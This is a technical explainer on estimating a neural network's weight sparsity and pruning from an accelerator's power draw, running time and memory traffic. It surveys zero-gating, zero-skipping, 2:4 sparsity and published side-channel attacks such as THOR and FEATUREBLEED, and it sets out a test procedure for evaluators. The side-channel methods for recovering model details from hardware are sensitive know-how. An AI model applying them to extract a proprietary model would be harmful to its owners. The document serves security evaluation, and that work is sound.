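# Inferring Weight Sparsity and Pruning from the Power Use of Neural Network Accelerators

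## Pruned networks, accelerators and power measurements

Inferring weight sparsity from power use means estimating how many of a neural network's stored numbers are zero by measuring the electricity a chip draws while running the network. Developers often set a large share of these numbers to zero so that the network needs fewer resources to run, and some chips use less energy or time to multiply by zero. Whether an observer can detect the zeros depends on the chip's circuits and on how closely the observer can measure its power use.

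### Weights, layers and multiply-accumulates

A neural network is a chain of layers. Each layer takes in a list of numbers, multiplies them by stored numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the results to the next layer. Training sets the weights, which then normally stay fixed during inference, when the trained network is used.

Take a single output of a single layer, with inputs 3, 5, 2 and 4 and weights 0.5, 0, −1 and 2. The layer computes their dot product:

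(3 × 0.5) + (5 × 0) + (2 × −1) + (4 × 2) = 1.5 + 0 − 2 + 8 = 7.5

A chip computes this output by adding one product at a time to a running sum. Each multiplication and addition is called a multiply-accumulate, or MAC, and this output takes four. The second MAC leaves the sum unchanged for any input, so a chip that skipped it would get the same answer.

Real layers do this on a much larger scale. Tasou, Mpakos and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Computations in Deep Learning Inference*, give the dimensions of one convolutional layer in Inception-V3, an image-recognition network. A convolutional layer slides small blocks of weights, called filters, across the whole image. This layer has 9,216 weights and its output has 147 × 147 positions, so each weight takes part in 21,609 multiplications per image and the layer needs about 199 million MACs. If 70% of its weights were zero, about 139 million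 of those MACs would be multiplications by zero. The effect of a single zero weight is far too small to notice, but this repetition could make the total effect visible from outside the chip.

An accelerator is a chip, or part of a chip, that does many MACs at once. Graphics processors (GPUs) are the most familiar kind. Others are Google's tensor processing units and designs for FPGAs, which are chips with reconfigurable circuits. Small devices often have no accelerator and run the network on an ordinary processor.

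### Pruning and the sparsity pattern

Pruning means setting weights to zero, or removing them, so that a network needs fewer resources to run. Weight sparsity is the share of weights that are exactly zero, which is 25% in the small example above. *Sparsity in Deep Learning* (Hoefler, Alistarh and colleagues, 2021), a survey of more than 300 papers, estimates that pruning can shrink models by a factor of 10 to 100 without significant loss of accuracy.

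The simplest method is magnitude pruning. The developer trains the network, sets the weights closest to zero to exactly zero, and usually trains the rest a little more to recover lost accuracy. The zero in the worked example might have been 0.02 before pruning. These zeros can fall anywhere in a layer, so hardware built for regular blocks of numbers has trouble taking advantage of them.

Removing whole filters avoids that trouble. As Hoefler and colleagues explain, the result is essentially a smaller dense network, which runs efficiently on the original hardware. The removed weights are no longer in memory, so they leave no zeros to affect the chip's power use, but an observer can instead detect that the layer performs fewer MACs. This reduction tends to show in the running time or energy use of any chip, including one that processes zeros like any other number.

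A compromise between these is 2:4 sparsity, in which at least two of every four neighbouring weights are zero. NVIDIA's GPUs have had special circuits for it since the Ampere generation. The GPU stores the two remaining values with a small index recording the position of each, and *Compression Trinity* (2026) describes how the hardware uses the indices to select the matching inputs and skip the rest. Current chips still have the circuits, but Qin (2026), in *Is 2:4 Sparsity Still Worth It?*, reports that vLLM and LLM Compressor, two widely used open-source tools for running and compressing language models, removed 2:4 support in 2026 because few users relied on it. An evaluator should therefore check whether the installed software uses the feature before assuming that a GPU does.

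The number of zero weights reveals much less than their positions. The mask records which positions are zero, most simply with one bit per weight. An observer who learns the exact number of zeros in the Inception-V3 layer gains at most about 13 bits of information, because that number can take only 9,217 values. If the layer is 70% sparse and its zeros could be anywhere, identifying the mask takes roughly 8,100 more bits even after the count is known.

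In 2:4 sparsity, exactly two weights in each group of four are zero. Every network pruned this way therefore has the same overall fraction of zeros, 50%, and from that fraction one can infer only that someone used the pattern. Two such networks can be told apart only by the mask, which has six possible arrangements per group, and by the values of the remaining weights.

A list of the fraction of zero weights in each layer gives more detail than the overall fraction but less than the mask. Such a list can be fairly distinctive, because developers seldom prune all layers equally. Tasou and colleagues note that some layers tolerate heavy pruning, while others, such as the downsampling layers of residual networks (a common family of image models), are usually pruned less. "Sparsity pattern" here means whatever an observer learns about the zeros, whether one fraction, a list by layer or the full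 mask.

### Zeros that change with the input

Activations, the values that pass from one layer to the next, can also be zero, and the share of them that are zero is the activation sparsity. Many networks apply a function called ReLU after each layer, which keeps positive numbers and turns negative ones into zero. ReLU leaves the output of 7.5 above unchanged. With inputs 1, 5, 4 and 1, the same weights give 0.5 + 0 − 4 + 2 = −1.5, which ReLU turns into zero. Whether an activation is zero can therefore depend on the input, while the zero weight stays the same for every input.

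An observer can begin to separate weight sparsity from activation sparsity by taking power readings over many inputs, since the contribution of the activations varies with the input while that of the weights stays fixed. Averaging the readings removes much of the variation, but the result still depends on the average share of zero activations. A network with many zero activations and few zero weights could therefore look like one with few zero activations and many zero weights.

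The confusion is more serious for some networks than for others. Image networks still mostly use ReLU or close relatives. Large language models tend to use smoother functions such as GELU and Swish, which shrink small values without making them exactly zero, so Tasou and colleagues do not rely on them to produce zeros as ReLU does.

### Why power depends on the data

A digital chip represents data as high and low voltages on its wires. Switching a wire from one to the other moves electric charge, and that costs energy. Chip designers commonly approximate the total power as

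P ≈ αCV²f + P₀

*Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) starts from this law in its analysis of GPU power measurements. C is the total capacitance of the logic, a measure of how much charge it takes to switch all of it. V is the supply voltage and f is the clock frequency. The activity factor α is the share of the capacitance that switches in one clock cycle, from 0 to 1. P₀ is the power not explained by switching. It includes leakage current and the power used by other components on the board, which *EnergAIzer* (2026), a method for estimating GPU power, treats as largely independent of the workload.

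The data affect power through α. A multiplier whose weight input stays at zero for several cycles switches fewer wires than one that receives a new value each cycle. Not every power model captures this. *EnergAIzer* uses a common simplification, setting α to the fraction of time that a unit is busy, so multiplying by zero counts the same as multiplying by any other value. A designer who relies on such a model would not find a leak caused by this difference in switching, even if the chip has one.

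Measurements confirm this effect on ordinary GPUs. In *Input-Dependent Power Usage in GPUs*, Gregersen, Patel and Choukse multiplied matrices of a fixed size on an NVIDIA A100 and changed only the values in them. Power varied by up to 38%, while the running time for each number format stayed the same to within microseconds. Setting some entries of random matrices to zero lowered the power, even though the standard software they used does not try to skip zeros.

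The cause is less certain than the effect. *Understanding the Impact of Input Entropy on FPU, CPU, and GPU Power* (2022) proposes bit flips as the explanation. The GPU it discusses has 3,456 double-precision arithmetic units, each with 192 input bits, and any of those bits may change from one cycle to the next. Gregersen and colleagues favour the same hypothesis, but they measured the power of the whole GPU and did not count flips inside it.

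The formula also shows that power can fall for reasons other than pruning, so a lower reading alone is not evidence of it. Suppose a chip draws 100 watts of constant power and 200 watts of switching power. If zeros reduce α by 10%, the total falls by 20 watts, or just under 7%. A 10% lower clock frequency would have the same effect. To infer sparsity from total power, one must therefore know the clock frequency and voltage or hold them steady.

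### Who can measure what

A power trace is a series of power readings taken while a device runs. Power is a side channel, a physical by-product of computing that carries information about the data. Running time and the traffic between a chip and its memory are also side channels. These channels can carry different information, since a chip may save energy on a zero without saving any time.

Several parties have an interest in what an accelerator's power use reveals about the network running on it. A company that sells devices containing its model wants to keep the model secret, while a competitor may want to recover it. *Physical Side-Channel Attacks on Embedded Neural Networks* (Méndez Real and Salvador, 2021) points out that tuning the weights is hard and that a competitor who recovered them could copy the product. A security evaluator wants to know what the competitor could find out, and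 has the easiest job because an evaluator can usually load networks of known sparsity onto the device and compare the power traces. The owner or inspector of a machine wants to check that it is running the model it is supposed to run.

What an outsider can find out depends on their access. Those with the closest access attach a probe to the device. In *SoK*, a review of physical attacks on neural networks, Horváth, Lauret and colleagues (2024) list what such attacks generally assume, which is that the attacker is near the hardware, the hardware has no countermeasures, and the attacker has an identical device to practise on. A practice device is especially useful for estimating sparsity because it lets an outsider make the same comparisons as an evaluator. Recent work still assumes this access. In *Power Side-Channel Membership Inference Attack on Embedded Machine Learning*, Sanjaya and Mishra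 (2026) used external probes and matching practice devices on two small microcontrollers. They tested whether a given example had been in the training data, but estimating sparsity would require the same access.

An inspector may have only a meter on the power supply. Its readings do not pass through any chip or software that the operator controls, as Kimpson and colleagues explain, but they are coarser. In tests on a desktop computer, *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026) compared once-a-second readings from a smart plug with the GPU's own power readings. In the cleaned data, power at the wall rose by 0.97 watts for each extra watt that the GPU reported, on top of about 76 watts for the rest of the computer. Such a meter can follow average GPU power quite well, but it is far too slow to isolate a layer that runs for a few thousandths of a second.

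Other observers don't need to touch the hardware, because many chips report their own power use to software. Intel processors do so through an interface called RAPL, and NVIDIA GPUs through one called NVML. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025) describes several attacks that recovered a network's architecture from such readings alone. Vendors restricted access to RAPL after the PLATYPUS attack used it to recover parts of encryption keys. *Can Autonomous Vehicles Keep Their Cool?* (2026) notes that restricting software readings does not protect against someone with physical access to the device.

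Users without administrator rights can still read power use on some GPUs. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (2026) reports that an unprivileged process, confined to a container and a small slice of a shared A100, could read the power of the whole card. In the main experiment, the observer took a reading every 20 milliseconds, which is 20 million cycles at a clock of 1 GHz. Readings this far apart are better suited to estimates for the whole network than for a single layer. The researchers also kept other jobs off the card, whereas on a busy shared GPU the reading would combine the power used by everyone's jobs.

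The weakest observer, such as a customer of an online service, can measure only response times. *Securing Deep Learning Hardware* (2026) describes a timing attack on networks that skip multiplications by zero. The attack predicted how a network would classify an input. This suggests that the zeros affecting the response times were in the activations, since the weights are the same for every input.

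Zeros usually don't affect response times on hardware that doesn't skip them, except perhaps near a chip's power limit. *Supercharging Olmo-core for Efficient and Scalable MoE Training* (2026) cites a test in which an A100 drew 67% more power with random matrices than with matrices filled with a fixed value. The random matrices brought the card close to its power limit and ran about 4% slower, probably because the chip lowered its clock speed to stay within the limit.

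### Three questions in order

Assessing a particular device involves three questions. The first is whether zero weights affect the chip's power, running time or memory traffic at all. If they do, the second is whether an observer with realistic access can estimate the zeros from a trace, and whether the estimate is one fraction for the whole network, a fraction for each layer or the mask. The third is whether that estimate identifies the weights. It can do so only by narrowing down a candidate set of known pretrained models, because a count of zeros gives no information about the values of the other weights.

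In *Open DNN Box by Power Side-Channel Attack*, Xiang, Chen and colleagues (2019) proposed estimating sparsity from power readings and then using the estimate to work out which pretrained weights a device was running. Their test device was a Raspberry Pi, a small single-board computer.

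## Finding out what a chip does with zero weights

The first step in assessing a device is to find out how it handles a weight of zero. It may multiply by zero like any other number, leave the multiplier idle for that cycle, skip the operation, or store the weights in a compressed form so that the zeros are never read from memory. This determines whether an evaluator should look for signs of pruning in the power use, the running time or the memory traffic.

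### Four ways to handle a zero weight

A processing element is a small circuit with a multiplier, an adder and a register for the running sum. Accelerators typically have hundreds or thousands of them. Suppose one computes the earlier example, with inputs 3, 5, 2 and 4 and weights 0.5, 0, −1 and 2.

Dense hardware, which treats zeros like any other number, needs four cycles. In cycle 1 the element fetches 3 and 0.5, multiplies them and sets the sum to 1.5. In cycle 2 it fetches 5 and 0, multiplies them and adds the result, which leaves the sum at 1.5. Cycle 3 brings the sum to −0.5 and cycle 4 brings it to 7.5.

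Zero-gating changes only cycle 2. A comparator detects the zero weight, and the element holds its multiplier idle and leaves the sum unchanged. The output still takes four cycles but needs only three multiplications. *Energy Efficient Hardware Acceleration of Neural Networks with Power-of-Two Quantisation* (Przewlocka-Rus and Kryjak, 2022) describes a unit of this type for an FPGA, which always takes ten cycles for a 3×3 filter, however many of the nine weights are zero.

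Zero-skipping removes cycle 2. After the first weight, the element goes straight to −1 and its matching input, 2, so it finishes in three cycles. The hardware has to find the next nonzero weight in time, which usually takes more complex circuits than gating, as Wu, Tsai and colleagues (2022) point out in *Sparseloop*, a method for modelling such accelerators. A skipping element stays busy, so its average power while running may hardly change, but skipping the zeros shortens the running time and so lowers the total energy.

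With compressed storage, memory holds only the nonzero weights 0.5, −1 and 2, plus a mask such as 1011 that marks their positions, so the chip fetches three weights instead of four. Wu and colleagues treat compression as a separate design choice from gating and skipping, because a chip can combine it with either. The number of cycles then depends on whether the chip puts the zeros back before it computes.

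| Hardware | Cycles | Multiplications | Weights fetched | Where zero weights may show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dense | 4 | 4 | 4 | Power, through reduced switching |
| Zero-gating | 4 | 3 | 4 | Power |
| Zero-skipping, uncompressed weights | 3 | 3 | 3 or 4 | Time and total energy |
| Compressed storage, zeros put back | 4 | 3 or 4 | 3 | Memory traffic, power |
| Compressed storage with zero-skipping | 3 | 3 | 3 | Memory traffic, time, total energy |

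A chip may also check only one of the two numbers it is about to multiply. *SparseMap* (2025), a framework for designing sparse accelerators, gives the research chip Eyeriss as an example of gating, in which a circuit stays idle when an element of its input is zero. Eyeriss stores its weights uncompressed, according to Wu and colleagues. Its successor, Eyeriss v2, compresses both weights and activations and skips zeros. A chip that "exploits sparsity" may therefore still reveal little about pruning if it checks only activations.

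Designers' labels can also mislead. Hsieh, Hong and colleagues (2025) describe a "zero-skipping" FPGA accelerator in *FPGA Co-Design for Efficient N:M Sparse and Quantized Model Inference*. N:M sparsity generalises the 2:4 pattern to N nonzero weights in every group of M. Each processing element checks whether the incoming weight is zero. If it is, the element passes the weight and activation to its neighbours without updating the sum. The zero still travels through the array and seems to occupy a cycle at each element, so this is zero-gating by the definitions used here. The design also stores the zeros in place, so pruning would not reduce the number of weights it fetches.

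### Counting the work in one layer

A convolutional layer with 3×3 filters, 64 input channels, 64 output channels and a 56×56 output map shows how much work is at stake. Qi, Zhang and Taha (2021), in *TRIM*, write a convolution as a set of nested loops with a single MAC in the innermost one, so the total is the product of the loop lengths. For one image this gives

3 × 3 × 64 × 64 × 56 × 56 = 115,605,504

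or about 115.6 million MACs. At 70% weight sparsity, a chip that skipped every zero weight would perform 34.7 million. A chip with zero-gating would still spend time on all 115.6 million, but its multipliers would be idle for 80.9 million of them.

On a chip with 576 processing elements that each do one MAC per cycle, the dense layer would take 200,704 cycles. Perfect skipping would reduce this to about 60,200. At 500 MHz, the layer would take 0.40 milliseconds without skipping and 0.12 with it, and a probe or an on-chip timer could easily detect the difference.

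Some zeros have causes other than pruning. Layers like this one usually pad the edges of the image with zeros to keep the output the same size. Here about 2.4% of the MACs involve a padding zero, whatever the weights are. Quantisation, which stores weights with fewer bits, also creates zeros. Przewlocka-Rus and Kryjak note that when weights have only four bits and evenly spaced values, rounding sets a relatively high percentage of them to zero. An observer who correctly detects these zeros could still wrongly conclude that someone had pruned the network.

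### Why real savings are smaller

*Sparse Compressed Spiking Neural Network Accelerator for Object Detection* (Lien and Chang, 2022) gives unusually detailed figures from simulations of the accelerator's layout, not from a manufactured chip. In a spiking network, layers pass each other zeros and ones instead of a range of values. The accelerator skips zero weights and gates zero activations.

Pruning removed 70% of this network's weights, but skipping them shortened the running time by only 47.3%, mainly because pruning removed a smaller share of the weights in the first few layers. Those layers have large feature maps, so they use each weight many times. The number of multiply-accumulate operations (MACs) also fell by 47.3%, so running time followed the share of MACs removed, not the share of weights. Two networks with equal weight sparsity could therefore run at quite different speeds on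 this chip.

Uneven work between processing elements can reduce the saving further. Suppose two elements have four weights each, with three nonzero weights in the first and one in the second. The four multiplications would take two cycles if the elements could share them equally, but the first element needs three cycles to do its own. Lien and Chang avoided this by having all 576 elements apply the same weight to different parts of the image. In simulation, designs that divided the elements among several input channels were slower, even with extra buffers to smooth out the differences in workload.

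A chip that stores weights in compressed form must also store the positions of the nonzero ones. The example layer has 36,864 weights. At one byte each, the nonzero weights take up about 11,060 bytes at 70% sparsity, and a mask with one bit per weight adds 4,608 bytes. The layer therefore shrinks by 57.5% rather than 70%. Lien and Chang report a similar reduction, 59.1%, in the memory traffic for their network's weights. The reduction depends on the format, so an observer who sees only the traffic needs to know the format to work out the sparsity.

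Weights may also be a small part of the total traffic. For each image, this accelerator moved about 189 MB of inputs to and from external memory but only 1.3 MB of weights. Lien and Chang estimate that the external memory used 108.38 millijoules per image, compared with 1.05 millijoules for the chip's core. A meter that covered both would barely register the effect of zero weights in the core. Enlarging the input buffer from 36 to 81 KB would cut the memory's energy use to 5.64 millijoules per image, so a modest design change can make that effect much easier to detect.

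Gating cut the switching power of the processing elements by only 46.6%, although 77.4% of activations were zero. These elements account for 41% of the core's power, so the saving for the whole core would be roughly a quarter. Since this chip skips zero weights and gates zero activations, pruning would show mainly in its running time, while activation sparsity would show in its power.

Comparable figures for gating zero weights are hard to find. Przewlocka-Rus and Kryjak expect pruning to save energy, with the amount depending on the network and how heavily it is pruned. Hsieh and colleagues report no computing times for their FPGA design and leave its power and energy to future work.

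### Hardware for 2:4 sparsity

GPUs with 2:4 circuits store two values from every group of four weights, so a layer that follows the pattern always takes half as many MACs as the dense version. For the example layer, that is 57.8 million MACs. If pruning leaves only one nonzero weight in a group, the second stored value is a zero, and the hardware multiplies by it anyway. A layer that follows the pattern therefore takes the same number of MACs whether 50% or 70% of its weights are zero.

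*Dissecting the NVIDIA Hopper Architecture through Microbenchmarking and Multiple Level Analysis* (2025) measured these circuits directly. On an A100, a dense matrix instruction took 24.6 cycles and its 2:4 counterpart took 24.5. The sparse instruction covers twice as many weights in that time, so throughput doubled from 311 to 623 trillion operations per second. On the newer H800, the sparse versions of the same type of instruction were on average only 1.42 times as fast as the dense ones.

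The gain also depends on how the software uses the GPU. On an RTX 3090, Hsieh and colleagues multiplied a 4096×4096 weight matrix by a batch of 512 inputs in 0.36 milliseconds with the dense circuits and 0.21 with the sparse ones. With a single input, the sparse version was slower, taking 0.18 milliseconds compared with 0.11 for the dense version. Running time can therefore help an observer tell whether a known GPU is using its 2:4 circuits.

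Power alone is a poor indicator of 2:4 sparsity. In the Hopper benchmarks, the A100 drew 173 watts for the dense 16-bit instruction and 199 watts for the sparse one, while the H800 drew almost the same power for both. An observer would have to multiply power by running time to see that the sparse version used less energy for the same layer.

### The dispute over commercial chips

Manufacturers rarely document what their circuits do with zeros outside the 2:4 pattern, so researchers have tried to infer it from measurements. Much of this work concerns Intel's Advanced Matrix Extensions (AMX), a matrix multiplier inside each core of recent Xeon server processors. Asher, Dizani and colleagues (2026) argue in *FEATUREBLEED* that AMX, Intel's older AVX vector instructions and the NVIDIA A100 all skip zeros.

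The main experiments simulated a service that looks up private information about a person and feeds it to a neural network. Different information produced different numbers of zero activations. Records with one surgical procedure code, for example, had 4% higher activation sparsity than records with another, and the network processed them faster. A classifier then used the response time, the network's answer and some non-sensitive attributes to guess which of ten procedures a record contained. It was right 61% of the time on AMX and 70% on the A100. With convolutional networks and 11 types of organ image, accuracy was only 25%.

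Since the weights never changed, these results are evidence about activation sparsity, not pruning.

The evidence about the hardware itself comes mostly from energy measurements. Asher and colleagues measured 12 nanojoules for an AMX operation in which every operand was zero and 15 nanojoules when every operand was one. A gap between zero and nonzero operands remained when they locked the processor's clock, so changes in clock speed can't be the only cause. They take this as confirmation of zero-skipping, but zero-gating would also save energy at a fixed clock, and so would dense hardware in which fewer wires switch. Establishing zero-skipping requires showing that the multiplier itself needs fewer cycles.

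A largely overlapping group of researchers had traced other AMX timing differences to power gating. In power gating, the chip cuts power to a circuit that has been idle for a while, and the circuit takes time to wake up. This is different from zero-gating, despite the similar name. In *GATEBLEED*, Kalyanapu, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025) varied the pause between AMX instructions and found five levels of delay. An instruction took about 50 cycles if the unit had just been in use and up to 20,000 after a long pause. The levels remained at fixed clock speeds and at every power limit they tried, and changing the operand values did not affect them.

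Both explanations could be right, since a chip might skip zeros and also power down when idle. It is still unclear why zeros make AMX faster. The most useful data come from Dizani, Ghanbari and colleagues (2025), whose attack, *THOR*, used AMX timing to find which of 64 weights were zero. A run of 1,000 AMX multiplications took 54,005 cycles on average with no zeros, 45,953 with half zeros and 38,747 with all zeros. This looks like zero-skipping, and Dizani and colleagues suggest a "zero-skipping-like mechanism".

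Other details fit that explanation less well. Runs with half zeros took 15% fewer cycles, and runs with all zeros took 28% fewer. Skipping every multiplication by zero would have saved far more. AMX can perform 1,024 8-bit MACs per cycle, so at full speed an instruction on full-sized matrices would take 16 cycles, but the all-zero runs took about 39 cycles per instruction. Much of the measured time must therefore have gone to something other than arithmetic, and the zeros may have shortened that part instead.

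Dizani and colleagues also found that the difference was significant only when AMX was "cold", meaning it had recently been idle. A multiplier that skips zeros should also save cycles when it is busy. Their measurements suggest that AMX has its own clock, which climbs through lower speeds before it matches the processor's, and that the time this takes depends on the operand values. Locking the processor's clock might not prevent this. A start-up effect that depends on the data is therefore a serious alternative explanation to zero-skipping, although how it would work in detail is unknown.

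Some evidence suggests that power gating isn't the whole explanation. According to Kalyanapu and colleagues, a Lenovo firmware update in June 2024 blocked the most serious attacks based on power gating. But Dizani and colleagues also tested the updated firmware and found that the timing still depended on the number of zeros.

The evidence that NVIDIA GPUs skip zeros is weaker. Asher and colleagues report that operand values changed the time of a matrix instruction on the A100 by 10,000 cycles on average, even with the clock locked. This is hard to reconcile with the near-identical running times that Gregersen and colleagues found on the same GPU model.

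Measurements on the H800 also suggest that the GPU does not skip multiplications by zero. In the Hopper benchmarks, a matrix instruction took 128 cycles whether the matrices held zeros or random numbers. In long runs, the GPU was 18% faster with zeros, at 688 trillion operations per second against 583. But its clock was also 18% faster, at 1,485 MHz against 1,260, because the random numbers pushed the card to its power limit, so the GPU did the same amount of work per cycle in both cases.

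Memory compression can produce a similar effect. *Stencil Computation at the Intersection of AI and HPC* (2026) tested a scientific simulation on an Intel Battlemage GPU, which compresses data in memory. With one program, throughput fell by 56%, from 35.8 to 15.6 billion points per second, when the initial data were random instead of zero. The zero-filled arrays compressed well, so they took less time to move. On such a GPU, the speedup in an all-zero test could look like zero-skipping even if the arithmetic circuits processed zeros like any other number.

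### A test with dense, half-zero and all-zero weights

An evaluator who can run code on the device can separate most of these explanations with a short series of matrix multiplications.

1. Lock the clock at a speed that keeps the chip well below its power limit, and record the actual clock speed throughout. Note the firmware version.
2. Prepare three weight matrices of the same size: one with no zeros, one with zeros in a random half of its positions, and one with only zeros. Add a fourth in which every weight has the same nonzero value. Use the same nonzero activations with all four.
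3. Keep the matrices small enough to stay in on-chip memory. Run each one many times without pauses, in random order, and discard the first runs. Record cycles, energy and, where possible, memory traffic.
4. Repeat the test with pauses of different lengths between multiplications.
5. Repeat it with matrices too large for on-chip memory.
6. Swap the roles, with the zeros in the activations and none in the weights.

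The fourth matrix is a control for memory compression. A constant compresses about as well as zeros do, but a chip cannot skip it.

| Result | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|
| More zeros mean fewer cycles, even without pauses | Zero-skipping |
| Cycles stay the same but energy falls | Zero-gating, or less switching in dense hardware |
| The delay depends on the pause but not on the zeros | Power gating |
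| Zeros save cycles only after a pause | A start-up effect that depends on the data |
| Time in seconds changes but the number of cycles does not | A change in clock speed |
| With large matrices, zeros and the nonzero constant are equally fast and random weights are slower | Memory compression |

The half-zero matrix matters because some hardware might skip only whole blocks of zeros. Such a chip would run faster on the all-zero matrix but not on one with scattered zeros, so magnitude pruning would not change its running time. If only the all-zero matrix runs faster, the evaluator should repeat the test with entire rows or blocks set to zero.

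Zero-gating and reduced switching both save energy without saving cycles, so this test cannot distinguish them. An evaluator who only needs to know whether the device leaks can treat them alike, since both may reveal zeros through power. A designer looking for the cause could compare the power used by two arrangements of weights with the same number of zeros. Alternating zero and nonzero weights keep the inputs of a dense multiplier switching, while long runs of zeros leave them unchanged. With zero-gating, the arrangement should matter less because the multiplier can hold its previous input during each zero. This comparison works only if the designer knows the order in which weights reach each multiplier.

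Tests on bare matrices can miss compressed formats, because software usually has to convert the weights to such a format before the hardware can use it. In the RTX 3090 tests by Hsieh and colleagues, for example, the GPU used its 2:4 circuits only after a separate conversion step. So the evaluator should also run a dense and a pruned version of a real network using the software installed on the device.

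## Predicting how zeros change power, energy and running time

An evaluator who knows how a chip handles zero weights can estimate how much pruning will change its energy use, power and running time. For an accelerator that gates or skips zeros, the evaluator can do this mostly by counting MACs. GPUs are harder to predict because their power depends on the order of the values as well as the number of zeros, and because a GPU at its power limit runs faster when its work takes less energy.

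### The energy of one layer

The energy that a layer uses has four parts:

E = (N_run × e_run) + (N_gated × e_gated) + E_data + (P₀ × t)

N_run is the number of MACs the chip carries out, and e_run is the energy each one uses. N_gated is the number of MACs for which the chip holds the multiplier idle. Each of these still uses a little energy, e_gated, because other parts of the processing element keep working. E_data is the energy spent moving weights, activations and results. P₀ is the constant power, and t is the layer's running time. A skipped MAC adds to neither count and takes no time. The mean power is E/t.

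*Sparseloop* uses the same division. It counts the operations a dense chip would perform, then sorts them into those that happen, those the chip gates and those it skips. Each type has its own energy per operation. Memory reads are sorted the same way, because a chip that finds a zero weight can also avoid fetching the matching activation.

This example uses illustrative numbers and leaves out data movement for now. A layer performs 100 million MACs at 1 picojoule (a trillionth of a joule) each, on a chip that draws 50 milliwatts of constant power. With no zero weights, the layer takes 1 millisecond. The MACs use 100 microjoules and the constant power adds 50, so the total is 150 microjoules and the mean power is 150 milliwatts.

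Suppose half the weights are zero and the chip gates their MACs, which then use 0.1 picojoules each. The 50 million remaining MACs use 50 microjoules, the 50 million gated ones use 5, and the constant power still adds 50. The total is 105 microjoules over the same millisecond, or 105 milliwatts.

If the chip skips the zeros instead, the remaining MACs again use 50 microjoules, but the layer finishes in half the time, so the constant power adds only 25 microjoules. The total is 75 microjoules in 0.5 milliseconds, which is again 150 milliwatts.

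| Weights and hardware | Energy | Running time | Mean power |
|---|---|---|---|
| No zeros | 150 µJ | 1 ms | 150 mW |
| 50% zero, gating | 105 µJ | 1 ms | 105 mW |
| 70% zero, gating | 87 µJ | 1 ms | 87 mW |
| 50% zero, skipping | 75 µJ | 0.5 ms | 150 mW |
| 70% zero, skipping | 45 µJ | 0.3 ms | 150 mW |

On the gating chip, mean power falls by 0.9 milliwatts for each percentage point of sparsity. On the skipping chip, energy and running time fall in the same proportion, so mean power stays at 150 milliwatts. An observer who recorded only the mean power while the layer ran could not detect pruning on that chip, but could detect it clearly from the running time or total energy.

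A slow meter can give a different reading because it also averages over the time between runs. Suppose the device processes one input every 2 milliseconds and idles at 50 milliwatts in between. Its average power is then 100 milliwatts with no zeros. At 50% sparsity, the average falls to 77.5 milliwatts with gating and 75 with skipping, so the readings would reveal pruning on both chips but would hardly distinguish one chip from the other. If the skipping device started each input as soon as it finished the last, the meter would read 150 milliwatts with or without pruning, and only the number of inputs processed per second would change.

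Pruning can even raise the power when some of the energy goes to data movement that zeros do not reduce, such as reading a large input image. If this movement adds 60 microjoules, the layer with no zeros uses 210 microjoules and draws 210 milliwatts. With half the weights skipped, it uses 135 microjoules in half the time, so it draws 270 milliwatts. This assumes that the memory can deliver the data twice as fast. If it can't, the layer takes longer than 0.5 milliseconds and the power rises less. Similarly, the A100 drew more power in sparse mode in the 2:4 tests described earlier.

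### From zero weights to saved work

The example assumes that each zero weight saves exactly one MAC's worth of work. On real accelerators the relation is looser.

Zero activations take away part of the effect. If a chip gates a MAC whenever either number is zero, and the zeros in the weights and activations are unrelated, the share of gated MACs is

1 − (1 − s_w)(1 − s_a)

where s_w is the weight sparsity and s_a the activation sparsity. With half the activations zero and no zero weights, the gating chip in the example draws 105 milliwatts. That is the same as with half the weights zero and no zero activations. With half of both zero, it draws 82.5 milliwatts. Pruning half the weights therefore lowers the power by 45 milliwatts when no activations are zero, but by only 22.5 when half of them are.

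The order in which a chip reuses its data also affects how much zeros save. Wu and colleagues give an example in which a chip reads one number from memory and multiplies it by four numbers from another matrix. It can skip the read only if all four are zero. If those four are weights with scattered zeros, the chip can skip about 6% of reads at 50% sparsity, 24% at 70% and 66% at 90%. If every group of four has exactly two zeros, the chip never skips a read, even though half the weights are zero.

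This is why *Sparseloop* needs a description of where the zeros are likely to be as well as how many there are. A designer can specify zeros that are scattered at random, follow a fixed pattern or lie along a diagonal band, or can supply the actual weights. Across several published accelerator designs, its average error was between 0.1% and 8%. For the gating chip at 50% sparsity, an 8% error is about 8.4 milliwatts, which corresponds to roughly nine percentage points of sparsity. A designer can use such a model to estimate whether a leak is likely to be large. An evaluator who wants to infer sparsity from a measured trace would do better to measure the same device running networks of known sparsity.

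### The simpler model from 2019

Xiang and colleagues based their sparsity estimates on a much shorter formula. They count a layer's multiplications and additions from its dimensions and multiply each count by an average cost per operation. For a convolutional layer with C input channels, an L × W input, N filters of size F × F and a stride of S (the step by which the filter moves), this gives

P = (p_m + p_a) × LWNCF² / S²

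where p_m and p_a are the costs of a multiplication and an addition. Pruning then enters as a single coefficient:

P′ = λP

An unpruned layer has λ = 1 and a pruned layer has a smaller λ. Xiang and colleagues assume that a weight's value hardly affects power unless the weight is zero.

The formula leaves out constant power, gated operations, data movement and running time. Multiplying the number of operations by the energy per operation gives an energy, which must be divided by the running time to get power. Omitting the division makes no difference when every network being compared has the same running time, but it makes a large difference on hardware that skips zeros.

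Xiang and colleagues do not specify how λ depends on the share of zeros, but it is most naturally read as the share of weights that remain, so a layer with half its weights zero should have λ = 0.5. In the worked example, an observer who measures the skipping chip's energy gets this value, since energy falls from 150 to 75 microjoules. An observer who measures its mean power gets λ = 1, and the layer seems unpruned. On the gating chip, power falls from 150 to 105 milliwatts, which gives λ = 0.7, so only 30% of the weights appear to be zero. Subtracting the 50 milliwatts of constant power first lowers λ to 0.55, or 45% zeros. This is still below the true 50% because gated MACs use a little energy.

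These errors matter less to an observer with labelled measurements than to someone calculating sparsity directly from the formula. Xiang and colleagues trained a classifier on power traces of known networks, without using the formula, and it identified the sparsity setting about three times in four. This method requires only that different settings produce different power readings.

### Why dense hardware also reacts to zeros

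Dense hardware carries out every MAC, so N_run is the same with or without pruning. Pruning changes e_run, because the energy of a MAC depends on how many wires switch.

The numbers reach a multiplier over a set of wires, one for each bit. In eight-bit form, 5 is 00000101 and 6 is 00000110. If the multiplier receives a 5 and then a 6, two wires switch. If it receives two zeros in a row, none do. But if a zero comes between the 5 and the 6, two wires switch when the zero arrives and two more when the 6 arrives. A zero weight therefore saves switching only when the value before or after it is also zero or has a similar bit pattern.

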